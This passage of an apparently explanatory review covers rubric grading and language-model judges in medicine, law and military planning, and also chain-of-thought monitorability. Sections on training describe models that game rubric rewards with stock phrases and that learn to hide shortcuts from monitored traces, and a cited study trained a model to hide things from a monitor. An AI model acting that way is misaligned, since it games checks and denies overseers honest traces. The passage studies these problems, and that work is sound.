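The judges caught most of the errors but also flagged about half of the intact solutions. If one solution in ten contained an error, o4-mini would flag 9.4% of all solutions correctly and 36.4% wrongly, so about a fifth of its flags would be right. The judges did better when they saw one step at a time, along with the steps before it. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini then flagged 10 to 11% of the intact steps, though DeepSeek-V3.1 still flagged 30%.

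Missing steps were harder for the judges to notice, apparently because they took smooth text to be complete. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of the solutions, the judges still gave them average scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4 for completeness. The reference score was 2.2, though it came from GPT-4.1, which could see the full solution, rather than from a person.

These judges date from 2025, and the test covers only mathematics. Clinical or legal traces may be harder to judge, because the errors o4-mini missed tended to be in steps with fewer mathematical symbols.

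### Solving problems without writing the steps

When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing, its answer has to depend partly on the written steps, which is a reason to expect the trace to reflect at least part of what produced the answer. This reason is getting weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are declining. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are declining faster than the institute expected.

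One of these properties is the model's need to write out its reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the institute's tests GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model the institute had tested before managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

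*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) links the ability to reason without writing to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers, can make models better at controlling what their traces contain. Wang, Low and colleagues call their two measures imperfect but still expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. A post by draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), collects further evidence for the link with pretraining.

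None of this proves that current traces are unfaithful, because a model that can solve a problem without writing may still use what it writes. But an auditor can no longer assume that a hard problem forced the model to reason in writing. The auditor can test this by having the model answer the same cases without a trace. If its accuracy stays the same, it didn't need the trace. Many professional checks are easy enough to do without one. For example, comparing a creatinine of 1.3 with a baseline of 0.9 takes one subtraction, which a current model hardly needs to write down.

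### How an unfaithful trace can still be useful

A trace can be useful even if it isn't faithful. A lawyer can read a judge's opinion and check whether the cited statute supports the ruling without knowing what persuaded the judge. A physician can check the trace about the breathless woman in the same way. If her calf is swollen, her surgery was recent and a scan confirms the clot, the diagnosis is justified even if the model took it from the letter.

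A trace can also reveal a fault that isn't visible in the output. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), includes tests that change something and observe the effect. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend using traces alongside other safety methods, because monitoring them will miss some misbehavior.

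This makes a trace better evidence of a problem than of its absence. If a model writes that it will skip the infection test, the auditor has good reason to investigate, but a model may also rely on something it never mentions in an unsuspicious trace. A justification also supports only the answer it comes with. A physician who confirms this woman's clot still doesn't know how the model will treat the next patient, so someone has to check the next justification too. An action log can show whether the model at least looked at the evidence.

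### Turning rubric scores into rewards

Developers also use rubrics to train models. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medicine and science. For each question, the model in training writes 16 answers. A judge grades every answer with a rubric for that question, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. In one version, the reward is:

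(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones .7 and optional ones .3. Faults have a weight of .9 and are worded so that an answer earns the weight by avoiding the fault. Suppose a rubric for the missed dose of warfarin has one criterion of each kind, with a total weight of 2.9. An answer that meets the first three but recommends a double dose gets 2.0/2.9, or .69. An answer that meets only the essential criterion and avoids the double dose gets 1.9/2.9, or .66. A benchmark with these weights would wrongly rank the dangerous answer higher, and training on the scores would make such answers more common.

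Another version, in which the judge reads the rubric but gives a single overall grade, worked best. The table shows how a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did on 1,000 HealthBench questions after training with different rewards on about 3,500 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall grade, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall grade, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
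| Rubric that a model wrote from the question alone | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

When Gunjal and colleagues trained on a separate set of medical questions, rewards based on rubrics led to HealthBench scores up to 31% higher than rewards based on overall grades without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded this test, so some of the gain may come from fitting GPT-4o-mini's grading biases. The science test avoided this problem because it was multiple choice, and the relative gain there was up to 7%.

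In *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians built a set of reusable medical criteria, and language models used them to write a rubric for each question. Each rubric item is linked to its original criterion, so the system can identify which criteria a model repeatedly fails. It then pauses reinforcement learning and trains the model on good answers that address those weaknesses.

The gains depended heavily on the kind of test. Qwen3-8B rose from 44.9 to 60.3 on HealthBench, which uses rubrics, but barely changed on two medical exams, going from 63.9 to 64.0 on MedQA and from 58.6 to 58.7 on MedMCQA. It probably learned to write fuller answers using knowledge it already had. That can help patients, but a hospital shouldn't take the 15-point rise as a gain in medical knowledge. The newer Qwen3.5-9B, however, also gained 7 points on MedQA.

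#### Rewards for single steps

A single reward for the finished work gives a model little information about which steps were good. If an agent's report scores well, training reinforces every step that led to it, including useless searches. If the agent finds the right evidence but writes a poor report, training discourages the searches too. Step-level criteria can score the searches separately from the report.

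*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that research a question on the web. For each criterion in the report's rubric, the judge keeps a list of the supporting evidence the agent has found so far. A step earns credit only for what it adds to that list. Suppose a criterion requires the definition of acute kidney injury. The first page that gives the threshold of 0.3 earns credit, and so does the search that found it. A second page with the same number earns nothing, but one that explains how to choose the baseline may earn some.

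These credits supplement the reward for the final report. Across four benchmarks, an agent built on Qwen3-8B averaged 58.2 with the report reward alone and 61.7 with credits for single steps added. The judge grades the information that a search or page returns, not the agent's thoughts about it, so the agent can't earn these credits just by writing that it searched carefully.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, reward the written reasoning itself, but only if it is useful. One model writes the reasoning, and a second, which doesn't change during training, uses it to produce the answer. The reward is:

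.5 × success + .5 × quality × uplift

Success is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Quality is a score from 0 to 1 given by a model trained on rubric grades. Uplift is how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate. If that model solves a problem 40% of the time without the reasoning and 70% with it, the uplift is .3. Reasoning with a quality of .8 that leads to a correct answer earns .5 + .5 × .8 × .3, or .62. High-quality reasoning earns nothing extra if it doesn't change the second model's success rate, and it loses points if it lowers that rate.

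Compared with rewarding only correct answers, this method raised average scores across three small models by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points in coding and 0.8 to 4.5 in mathematics. The second model works from the reasoning it is given, and the uplift measures how much that text affects its answers. The reward does not depend on how the first model arrived at the text, so it does not directly measure faithfulness.

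### Learning to satisfy criteria superficially

A reward depends on what the judge marks as met, which isn't always what the criterion's author intended. Suppose a criterion requires the trace to consider other diagnoses. Before training, a model that names alternatives has often actually weighed them, so the criterion works reasonably well. During training, a few of the 16 answers include a sentence such as "Pneumonia and a heart attack are less likely", with no reasons. If the judge accepts that sentence, those answers score above average and the sentence becomes more common. Eventually it appears in nearly every trace, even when the model decided on the diagnosis at once, and the criterion no longer distinguishes careful traces from careless ones.

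For example, the KMed team's model learned to write long answers when each criterion earned points. Expert criteria don't prevent this by themselves, because a judge can accept an empty phrase just as easily when the criterion is good. More specific wording helps. "Explains that the clear X-ray makes pneumonia unlikely" is harder to satisfy with a stock phrase than "considers alternatives", but a model can still learn to add the explanation after choosing its answer.

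#### Penalties on written reasoning

Penalizing bad reasoning can also teach a model to leave it out of its traces. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts across a set of tasks and mentions 90 of them in its traces. The developer then trains it with a penalty on every trace that mentions a shortcut. Afterward, the model takes 60 shortcuts on the same tasks and mentions only 30, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts rises from 10 to 30.

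An auditor who read only the traces would see shortcuts fall by two-thirds, from 90 to 30. The actual total fell by only 40%, from 100 to 60, because the number left out of the traces rose from 10 to 30.

#### Why an audit and a reward have different effects

Grading a finished trace doesn't change the model that wrote it, so a model that tends to mention its shortcuts will keep mentioning them, and an auditor can keep finding them. When the same grade is used as a reward in training, the model can raise it either by reasoning better or by writing a trace that looks better. Training reinforces both, because the grader sees only the text. The model is likely to learn the easier change first, which is often to keep using a shortcut that works and leave out the sentence that mentions it.

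The line between auditing with rubric scores and training on them is not always sharp. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best-scoring traces has selected for high scores, even if no score served as a reward. The effect is much weaker than that of adjusting the model after every batch of answers, but it grows with the number of versions. An auditor can reduce the problem by keeping some criteria secret from the developer and comparing traces with action logs, which record some shortcuts whether or not the model mentions them.

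Rewarding traces may not always make them less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for traces that give a reader more information about the model's own output. A vague trace that could precede any answer gets a low reward. No judge scores how good the reasoning looks, so the model gains nothing by hiding a fault from one. Bakker and Anwar tested the reward on three models whose traces had become less informative, one of them through training that taught it to hide things from a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. But a trace can predict an answer without having produced it. The trace about the breathless woman points clearly to a pulmonary embolism, and would do so even if the model had copied the diagnosis from the letter.

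## How closely language model judges agree with experts

A rubric score depends on who or what judges whether each criterion is met. When the judge is a language model, researchers check its judgments against those of experts.

### One judgment, step by step

In the simplest design, the judge receives an answer and one criterion and decides whether the answer meets it. In the kidney case, one judgment might look like this.

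| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Answer to grade | A report containing the sentence "Creatinine peaked at 1.3 mg/dL, 40 hours after the scan" |
| Criterion | The report gives the highest creatinine in the 48 hours after the scan as 1.3 mg/dL |
| Question | Does the report meet the criterion? |
| Quotation | "Creatinine peaked at 1.3 mg/dL" |
| Reason | The report gives the required value, and 40 hours is within the period |
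| Verdict | Met |

A program then looks up the criterion's weight and adds it to the total. This avoids the arithmetic mistakes that language models sometimes make, and it lets an auditor change the weights later without regrading the answers. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 649 open-ended questions on Chinese law, divides the work this way, with a judge that checks each criterion separately and never calculates a score.

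A program can also check that the quotation appears in the report, which catches invented evidence. However, Nagl points out that an accurate quotation does not prove that the criterion is met. If the report said "A creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL would count as an injury", the judge could quote it accurately and still be wrong to give credit, because the sentence does not describe this patient. When the judge marks something as missing, it often has nothing to quote.

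In one example from *LEXRUBRIC*, three parties have competing claims on a car. A repairer is keeping it until the owner pays the bill (a lien), one creditor has a registered mortgage on it, and another took it as a pledge. The model's answer ranks the repairer first, the mortgage second and the pledge third. The judge gives it 26 points, 10 for this order and 8 for each of two supporting reasons, but none for criteria that require particular articles of the Civil Code. One of the 8-point criteria requires stating that a lien is a statutory right and takes priority. The published answer gives the priority but never calls the lien statutory, so a stricter grader could have withheld those 8 points.

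Benchmarks differ in what else the judge sees. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, leaves out the original task because the criteria should make sense without it. In *MA-Bench*, the test of military planning briefs, the judge reads the whole rubric at once and lists only the criteria that the brief fails, with a quotation and a reason for each. Any criterion it doesn't list counts as passed. This takes one call per brief, but if the judge overlooks a missing point, the brief gets credit for it. An overlooked negative criterion makes the brief lose points, because a "pass" on a negative criterion means that the mistake is present.

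### Agreement with experts

For PRBench, the finance and law benchmark, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three candidate judges grade answers to 101 tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answers.

| Grader | Average kappa with the experts | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .605 | .802 |
| o4-mini | .603 | .801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .535 | .765 |
| The other expert | .589 | .813 |

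The two better judges agreed with an expert about as often as the other expert did, and Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. They also note that the macro-F1 scores of both their judges and their experts are higher than those reported for HealthBench.

*ProfBench* reports less favorable results. When two further experts regraded 1,127 of its verdicts, the experts' agreement was very high, with a kappa of .912. The best of more than 40 judge configurations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro-F1 of .792. If both graders mark "met" equally often, macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa)/2, so Gemini's score corresponds to a kappa of about .58.

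Gemini therefore agreed with the experts about as closely as the better PRBench judges did, but the *ProfBench* experts agreed with one another much more closely. Whether a judge matches the experts depends heavily on how much the experts agree with one another. Nagl finds that studies of legal grading rarely report that agreement.

Agreement also varies by field. Gemini's macro-F1 was .873 in physics and .826 in consulting, but .719 in finance and .702 in chemistry. The overall figure therefore overstates how well Gemini grades financial work.

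For *LEXRUBRIC*, three legal experts graded six models' answers to 50 questions. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, gave the same verdict as an expert 79% of the time, with an average kappa of .589. A question has 19 criteria on average, so the judge and an expert would disagree on about four per answer.

Some of these disagreements cancel out when researchers average scores over many answers. The judge that Wang and colleagues chose for *ProfBench* differed from the experts' total score by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points for each of three models. In *LEXRUBRIC*, which compared six models, the judge and an expert put 90% of the pairs in the same order, disagreeing on one or two of the 15. A judge may therefore be good enough to compare models even if its verdicts on single answers still need checking.

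In the most recent of these tests, from October 2026, GPT-5.6 was the judge for *MA-Bench*, and its kappa with the majority of four experts was .54. Newer judges therefore do not clearly agree with experts more than the 2025 models in PRBench did, though the tasks differ and disagreement among the experts limits how high kappa can go.

### Comparing a judge with a majority

In *MA-Bench*, four military planners each graded the same 190 items, drawn from ten briefs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues required a judge's kappa with the planners' majority to be at least as high as the planners' average kappa with one another, and its F1 on failed criteria to be at least .80. GPT-5.6 met both conditions, with a kappa of .54, compared with .43 among the planners, and an F1 of .82.

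The comparison favors the judge, so it doesn't establish that the judge did better than the planners. A majority, like a panel's average, is easier to match than a single planner. The planners also split two against two on 26 items. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had to leave these out of the judge's figure because there was no majority, but those items still count in the planners' figure.

Suppose four experts and a judge each mark 80% of criteria correctly and make their mistakes independently, and that half of the criteria are met. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time (.8² + .2²), for a kappa of .36. When at least three of the four experts agree, their shared answer is right about 97% of the time. The judge then agrees with that answer 78% of the time (.8 × .97 + .2 × .03), for a kappa of .56. This is .20 higher than the kappa between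 two experts, even though the judge is no more accurate than any expert.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report two fairer comparisons. When they treated the judge as a fifth planner, its average kappa with the others was .40, compared with .43 among the planners. They also compared each planner with the majority of the other three. The planners averaged .52 on this test, and the judge averaged .46. By both measures, the judge agreed with the planners slightly less than they agreed with each other, but 190 items are too few to be sure of such small differences.

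### Agreement and accuracy

Even in a fair comparison, a language model judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other can be wrong. When two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is mistaken. A judge can match their average agreement while making different mistakes, possibly on more important criteria.

In *MA-Bench*, agreement was weakest on the most serious faults.

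| Type of criterion | Kappa between judge and majority |
|---|---|
| Slightly important | .83 |
| Important | .65 |
| Critically important | .49 |
| Detrimental | .37 |
| Critically detrimental | .21 |

The last row covers 22 items, each describing a grave mistake. The published percentages imply that the judge marked the mistake as present in ten items, and a majority of planners did so in two of those ten. The judge may have been too severe, or the planners may have missed some mistakes. The confusing meaning of a "pass" on negative criteria probably also contributed, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected thirteen criteria that had this meaning reversed. Until experts recheck the corrected criteria, the number of grave mistakes attributed to each model is uncertain.

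Judges also agree with one another more than they agree with experts. Claude Opus 5 had a kappa of .61 with GPT-5.6 on a large set of *MA-Bench* verdicts, but only .34 with the planners' majority on the smaller expert sample. In *LEXRUBRIC*, three other judges ranked 18 models almost exactly as Qwen3.6-27B did, reversing only one or two of the 153 pairs, partly because four of the models were very weak and therefore easy to rank. Judges may share habits that experts don't have, so a second model's agreement can't replace a check by experts.

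### Uneven treatment of models

A judge that is equally lenient with all models doesn't change their ranking, but it can distort the comparison if it is more lenient with some, especially those from its own developer.

Wang and colleagues measure agreement between the judge and experts by comparing how often each marks criteria as met. If experts mark 60% of the criteria as met for a model's answers and the judge marks 65%, the judge's bias for that model is +5 percentage points. They calculate this bias for answers from o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, then subtract the lowest from the highest to get a bias index.

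| Judge | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok 4 | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | −0.5 | −5.6 | −5.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.1 | +2.8 | +2.1 | 1.0 |

GPT-4.1 grades all three models leniently, and almost equally so. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning grades o3, another OpenAI model, about 5 points more generously than the other two. GPT-4.1-nano, also from OpenAI, grades o3 most harshly, so a high index does not always mean that a judge favors its own family. A low index doesn't rule out favoritism either. None of the graded answers came from a Gemini model, so the test can't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro favors its own family.

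To account for bias, *ProfBench* chooses the judge with the highest macro-F1 after subtracting the bias index. More reasoning did not always improve this score. When the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B went from low to high reasoning effort, its macro-F1 rose from 77.3 to 78.4, but its bias index rose from 0.6 to 3.0. Wang and colleagues therefore used high effort only for criteria in physics, chemistry and style, and low effort for the rest. This gave a macro-F1 of 78.7 and a bias index of 0.5, for a combined score of 78.2. That equaled Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, at a cost of 70 cents instead of about $41. They appear to have chosen this combination from results on the same tasks, so it might do somewhat worse on new ones.

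Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested whether judges favor models from their own family by comparing pairs of judges. They measured how much higher one judge scored its own family than a second judge did, then subtracted how much higher it scored all other families. If judge A scores its own family .04 higher than judge B does, and every other family .03 higher, only .01 could be favoritism, because the rest is general leniency. Across GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, the results ranged from −.029 to +.005, so these judges showed almost no preference for their own families.

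### Wording, order and missing knowledge

Small changes to the instructions can affect a judge as much as a change of model. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tried two versions of the scoring rule on the items that the planners had graded. The judge's kappa with the majority was .54 with the stricter version and .46 with the other.

The order in which a language model judge reads material can also affect its verdicts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, lists order effects among the known biases of these judges. If a judge reads all the criteria together, an auditor can shuffle them and grade the same answers again to see whether the verdicts change. Grading each criterion in a separate call removes the problem but costs more. Judges also tend to favor long answers, and text inside an answer can sway their verdicts.

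A judge may also lack the knowledge to apply a criterion. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) gives the example of checking whether a dose matches current prescribing information. If the judge doesn't have the current dose and the criterion doesn't include it, the judge has to rely on its training and may accept an outdated dose or reject a valid new treatment because it is unfamiliar.

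A judge may not need to be able to write a good answer to recognize one. In *MA-Bench*, models did much better on criteria whose answer was stated in a document than on those that required inference. Yet the judge's kappa with the planners' majority was almost the same for both, .53 and .51. The criteria state what the brief should contain, so the judge doesn't have to infer it.

More reasoning seems to help judges apply some kinds of criteria but not others. In *ProfBench*, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high increased its macro-F1 from 86.8 to 90.2 in physics and from 64.8 to 79.1 on style criteria, such as rounding every share price to two decimals. Its finance score fell slightly, from 71.2 to 69.4. Although extra reasoning can help a judge with calculations, it can't supply a professional convention that the judge hasn't learned.

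### Remedies and their effects

One remedy is to show the judge how an expert graded another answer to the same task. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, does this for tasks in finance, law, medicine and other fields. Experts grade an answer by GPT-5 on every criterion and explain each verdict, and senior experts check their work. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives this graded answer before it grades a new one.

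The judge agreed with experts more often than it disagreed, by 52 percentage points. If there were no ties, that means 76% agreement and 24% disagreement. Liu, Ma and colleagues report that this is significantly better than judging without an example but give no figure for comparison, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The method also requires an expert to grade at least one answer for every task, so they used only 245 of their 1,346 tasks in the main evaluation.

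#### Tools for checking evidence

A judge can use tools to check what it can't reliably determine by reading. Liu and Wang built a judge that checks countable criteria with short programs and may cite a result only if a program returned it. Their system, which used models with 4 billion parameters, agreed with people's preferences more often than rival rubric systems twice its size. The advantage was clearest on instruction-following tests, where many requirements are countable. However, the system also writes criteria differently from its rivals and was trained differently, so the tools may account for only part of the gain.

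Other judges search for documents, inspect files or rerun an agent's work. You et al. used three benchmarks to compare five judges that do this or pass the checking between several models, and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly test whether a judge prefers the same answer as people do, which often requires no outside evidence. This makes them a poor test of whether a judge can find the current dose of a drug.

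#### Several judges and repeated runs

Combining several judges can improve accuracy if they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would be right about 90% of the time by majority vote. Real judges share many errors, so the gain is likely to be smaller. Weaker judges can also outvote the best one. In *MA-Bench*, GPT-5.6 had a kappa of .54 with the planners' majority, compared with .43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and .34 for Claude Opus 5. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the other two judges only to check the ranking of models, which largely held up, with rank correlations of .89 to .94 between judges.

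Running the same judge again changed the results little in these studies, and it wouldn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 and bias index in *ProfBench* varied by no more than 0.2 percentage points over three runs. In *MA-Bench*, a repeat run changed the judge's kappa by .004.

#### Five grading methods compared

Dev and colleagues tested whether more elaborate grading methods bring a judge closer to human grades. They compared five:

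- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one grade.
- **Rewritten rubric:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the judge decides on each required element separately, and the results are added up.
- **Decomposed criteria:** a model breaks the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program sets their weights.
- **Optimized prompt:** a program repeatedly adjusts the instructions to reduce grading errors on practice examples written by a model.

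The four test sets were student essays, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, written answers about biology, and logs of AI agents ordering DNA. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the human grades as a share of the grading scale, so lower is better.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | Agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | .134 | .098 | .120 | .038 |
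| Rewritten rubric | .131 | .436 | .129 | .133 |
| List of items | | | .144 | .086 |
| Decomposed criteria | .136 | .235 | | |
| Optimized prompt | .202 | .469 | .122 | .188 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best in every column. The optimized prompts probably did badly on real answers because they fitted the practice examples too closely. On the essays, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric was also closer to the expert grades than three people without special training were. On the biology answers, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

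These results seem to count against splitting a rubric into yes-or-no criteria, but they are only weak evidence against expert-written rubrics such as PRBench's. A model wrote the yes-or-no criteria, and the program set their weights using model-written examples. The human grades for the essays and agent logs were also overall grades, which a judge may match more easily by giving an overall grade itself.

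The biology questions come closest to a professional rubric, because experts listed 1 to 22 required elements for each one. On these questions, grading the elements separately made GPT-4.1 slightly less accurate but helped the smaller models. GPT-4o mini's error fell from .175 to .148 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from .263 to .155. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. All five models in the study are old and none is a reasoning model, so an auditor using a current model as a judge would have to repeat the comparison on expert-graded answers.

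## Why professional work is hard to capture in fixed criteria

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give a misleading score if the criteria don't match what makes the work good. Writing better criteria helps, but some of the mismatch comes from the nature of professional work.

### Experts disagree about the standard

Nagl reports that graders in Germany disagree about as much as the 17 American law professors, whose individual grades had a reliability of .58. In one mock exam for beginners, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 answers on the German scale from 0 to 18 points, using a model solution but no scheme for distributing the points. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart. In another German study, the reliability of a single reviewer was .63.

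A shared grading scheme removes some causes of disagreement. Suppose an answer treats the main issue well but misses two minor ones. One grader thinks the main issue is nearly the whole case and gives 14 points. Another counts one issue out of three and gives 6. If a scheme assigns 12 of the 18 points to the main issue, both graders give it the same weight. In a German mock exam in public law, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a shared scheme and 2.94 points with one. Two different groups of graders took part, so differences between the groups may explain some of the improvement.

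Even with the scheme, a spread of nearly three points remained. Some graders are stricter than others, and people read the same criterion differently. Organizers of large exams therefore also have graders practice on the same answers, and mix in answers with known scores to catch anyone whose standards drift. Two people may grade each answer independently, as in the new American bar exam, NextGen.

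Clearer wording is an easier remedy, but it may only make graders more consistent with one another. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a method for clarifying criteria without human grades. The clarified criteria made model judges agree more with one another, but not with people. For example, if someone rewrites "cites sufficient authority" as "cites at least two cases", every judge will count cases, while a lawyer may be satisfied with one leading case.

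A grading scheme can also hide a disagreement that has no correct resolution. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which three examiners graded the same answers. By a measure similar to kappa, their agreement was .75 where the grading rules were explicit but .36 overall. In a case the rules did not cover, 22 of 26 model judges gave scores in or near the range of the majority's reading. None adopted the minority's reading, although it was also defensible. A rubric based on the majority view would hide the disagreement in the same way.

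An auditor can accept a set of grades wherever experts have good reasons for more than one. Allowing for multiple grades also matters when choosing a judge. In a study that Nagl cites, judges selected for matching a single forced label performed up to 31% worse.

### Several answers can be defensible

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1991 that examiners may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate supports it with weighty reasons. This doesn't guarantee a high mark, because a candidate can argue a defensible position badly.

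When only the conclusion is in dispute, a rubric can give credit for the argument. For example, the criterion could be "Uses the wording of the email to argue whether it was a binding offer" instead of "Concludes that the email was a binding offer", which would penalize every candidate who reasonably disagrees.

Criteria are harder to write when a candidate's conclusion on one question determines what they have to discuss next. In Nagl's example, the answer to question A determines whether step B arises. Question A might be whether two companies formed a contract, and step B whether one of them broke it. The rubric gives four points for A and six for B.

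- **No contract, defensibly argued:** The candidate has no reason to discuss a breach, so B should neither earn nor cost points. The exception is a task that also asks what would follow if there were a contract.
- **No contract, wrongly argued:** The candidate has made a mistake in A. The absence of B is a follow-on error, meaning that it results only from the earlier decision.
- **A new mistake in B:** A candidate who discusses the breach and makes an unrelated mistake there loses points for that mistake, whatever happened in A.

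Marking B as "not applicable" still leaves the grader to decide what the total should be. If the total stays at ten, a candidate who defensibly found no contract can earn at most 40%. If the grader rescales the total to four, a much shorter answer can earn 100%. Nagl recommends a separate path through the rubric, with points that reflect equal performance and not equal length. The path for "no contract" might, for instance, give all ten points for a fuller analysis of offer and acceptance.

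The grader also has to record why a step is missing. It should treat a candidate who ran out of time before reaching the breach differently from one who had no reason to discuss it. If an answer contradicts itself about the contract, the grader should not simply pick the path that earns the most points.

#### Penalizing one mistake twice

A candidate who wrongly finds no contract loses points in A. If the grader also gives zero for B because the discussion is missing, the candidate could lose all ten points for one mistake. The kidney report with the misread baseline had the same problem.

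German examination law forbids counting an error twice but lets the examiner decide how much the original error should weigh. Some discretion makes sense because a candidate who wrongly concludes that no contract exists may have avoided the hardest part of the case. Completely ignoring the missing part could then reward the mistake.

It is unclear how well model judges follow such rules. Nagl found no study that tested an automatic grader of legal answers on alternative paths or follow-on errors. The closest evidence comes from a model judge that compared German case solutions with a reference solution. It disagreed with human graders most on presentation and on results that candidates had reached by a different route.

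An auditor can test a judge by editing an answer. The auditor changes the decision on the contract, makes the later steps follow from the new decision, and checks whether the score changes only as much as the examiner's rule allows. The auditor can also add a mistake to a later step to test whether the judge still detects errors there.

### One grave error can outweigh the rest

An appeal whose content would earn 95 points out of 100 may be worthless to a client if it arrives a day late. Examiners use the term "cardinal error" for an error that is enough by itself to fail the work.

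In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested how a model judge handles such errors. They gave three models the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, the candidate receives the facts of a case and writes a judgment. To pass, the candidate must score at least 50 of 100 points and make no cardinal error.

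The official committee failed all three judgments. GPT-4o then graded them using the correct legal analysis and eight criteria drawn from the committee's documents. In the table, the committee's points come first and GPT-4o's second.

| Part (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18, 15 | 10, 18 | 1, 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0, 28 | 0, 28 | 0, 28 |
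| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5, 27 | 8, 27 | 4, 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 9 |
| Language (10) | 7, 8 | 7, 8 | 3, 8 |
| Total (100) | 37, 88 | 30, 90 | 8, 85 |

GPT-4o, the judge model, also missed how much the three judgments differed. Its totals were at most 5 points apart, while the committee's were up to 29 points apart. Bielik, a small Polish model, dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding. GPT-4.1 built its reasoning around a legal problem that was not in the case, and Claude cited nonexistent articles. The committee members said the judgments looked convincing until they read them closely.

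None of the eight criteria covered cardinal errors, but a rule that fails any judgment containing one works only if the judge notices the error. GPT-4o gave 28 of 30 points for the use of law where the committee gave none. The committee's totals were below 50, so all three judgments would have failed even without the rule on cardinal errors. The study is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o overlooked basic faults than that adding up points hid a single one.

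More specific criteria might have helped. A single 30-point item covered whether the judgment used existing, necessary and applicable laws. An instance-specific rubric could instead list the articles that decide the case, and any judgment that relied on an invented one would fail. Nagl notes that nobody has tested whether defining the cardinal errors in advance would have caught these failures. The study also covers only three judgments and one judge, which is now old.

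Experts would first have to agree on the criteria, and Nagl reports that examiners differ on which errors should fail an answer. Even the feedback in the study by Karp and colleagues is inconsistent. The committee reportedly criticized Claude for naming one adjudicator when the case required three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when it required one. The study does not explain the contradiction.

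### Quality may not divide into parts

An experienced lawyer may recognize at once that one brief is more persuasive than another but be unable to list in advance what makes a brief persuasive. If much of the quality of legal work can't be specified in advance, comparing whole documents should work better than adding up points on a rubric.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against an opponent's brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality. For each task, a practicing lawyer either scored three answers, one at each level, with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience.

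| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
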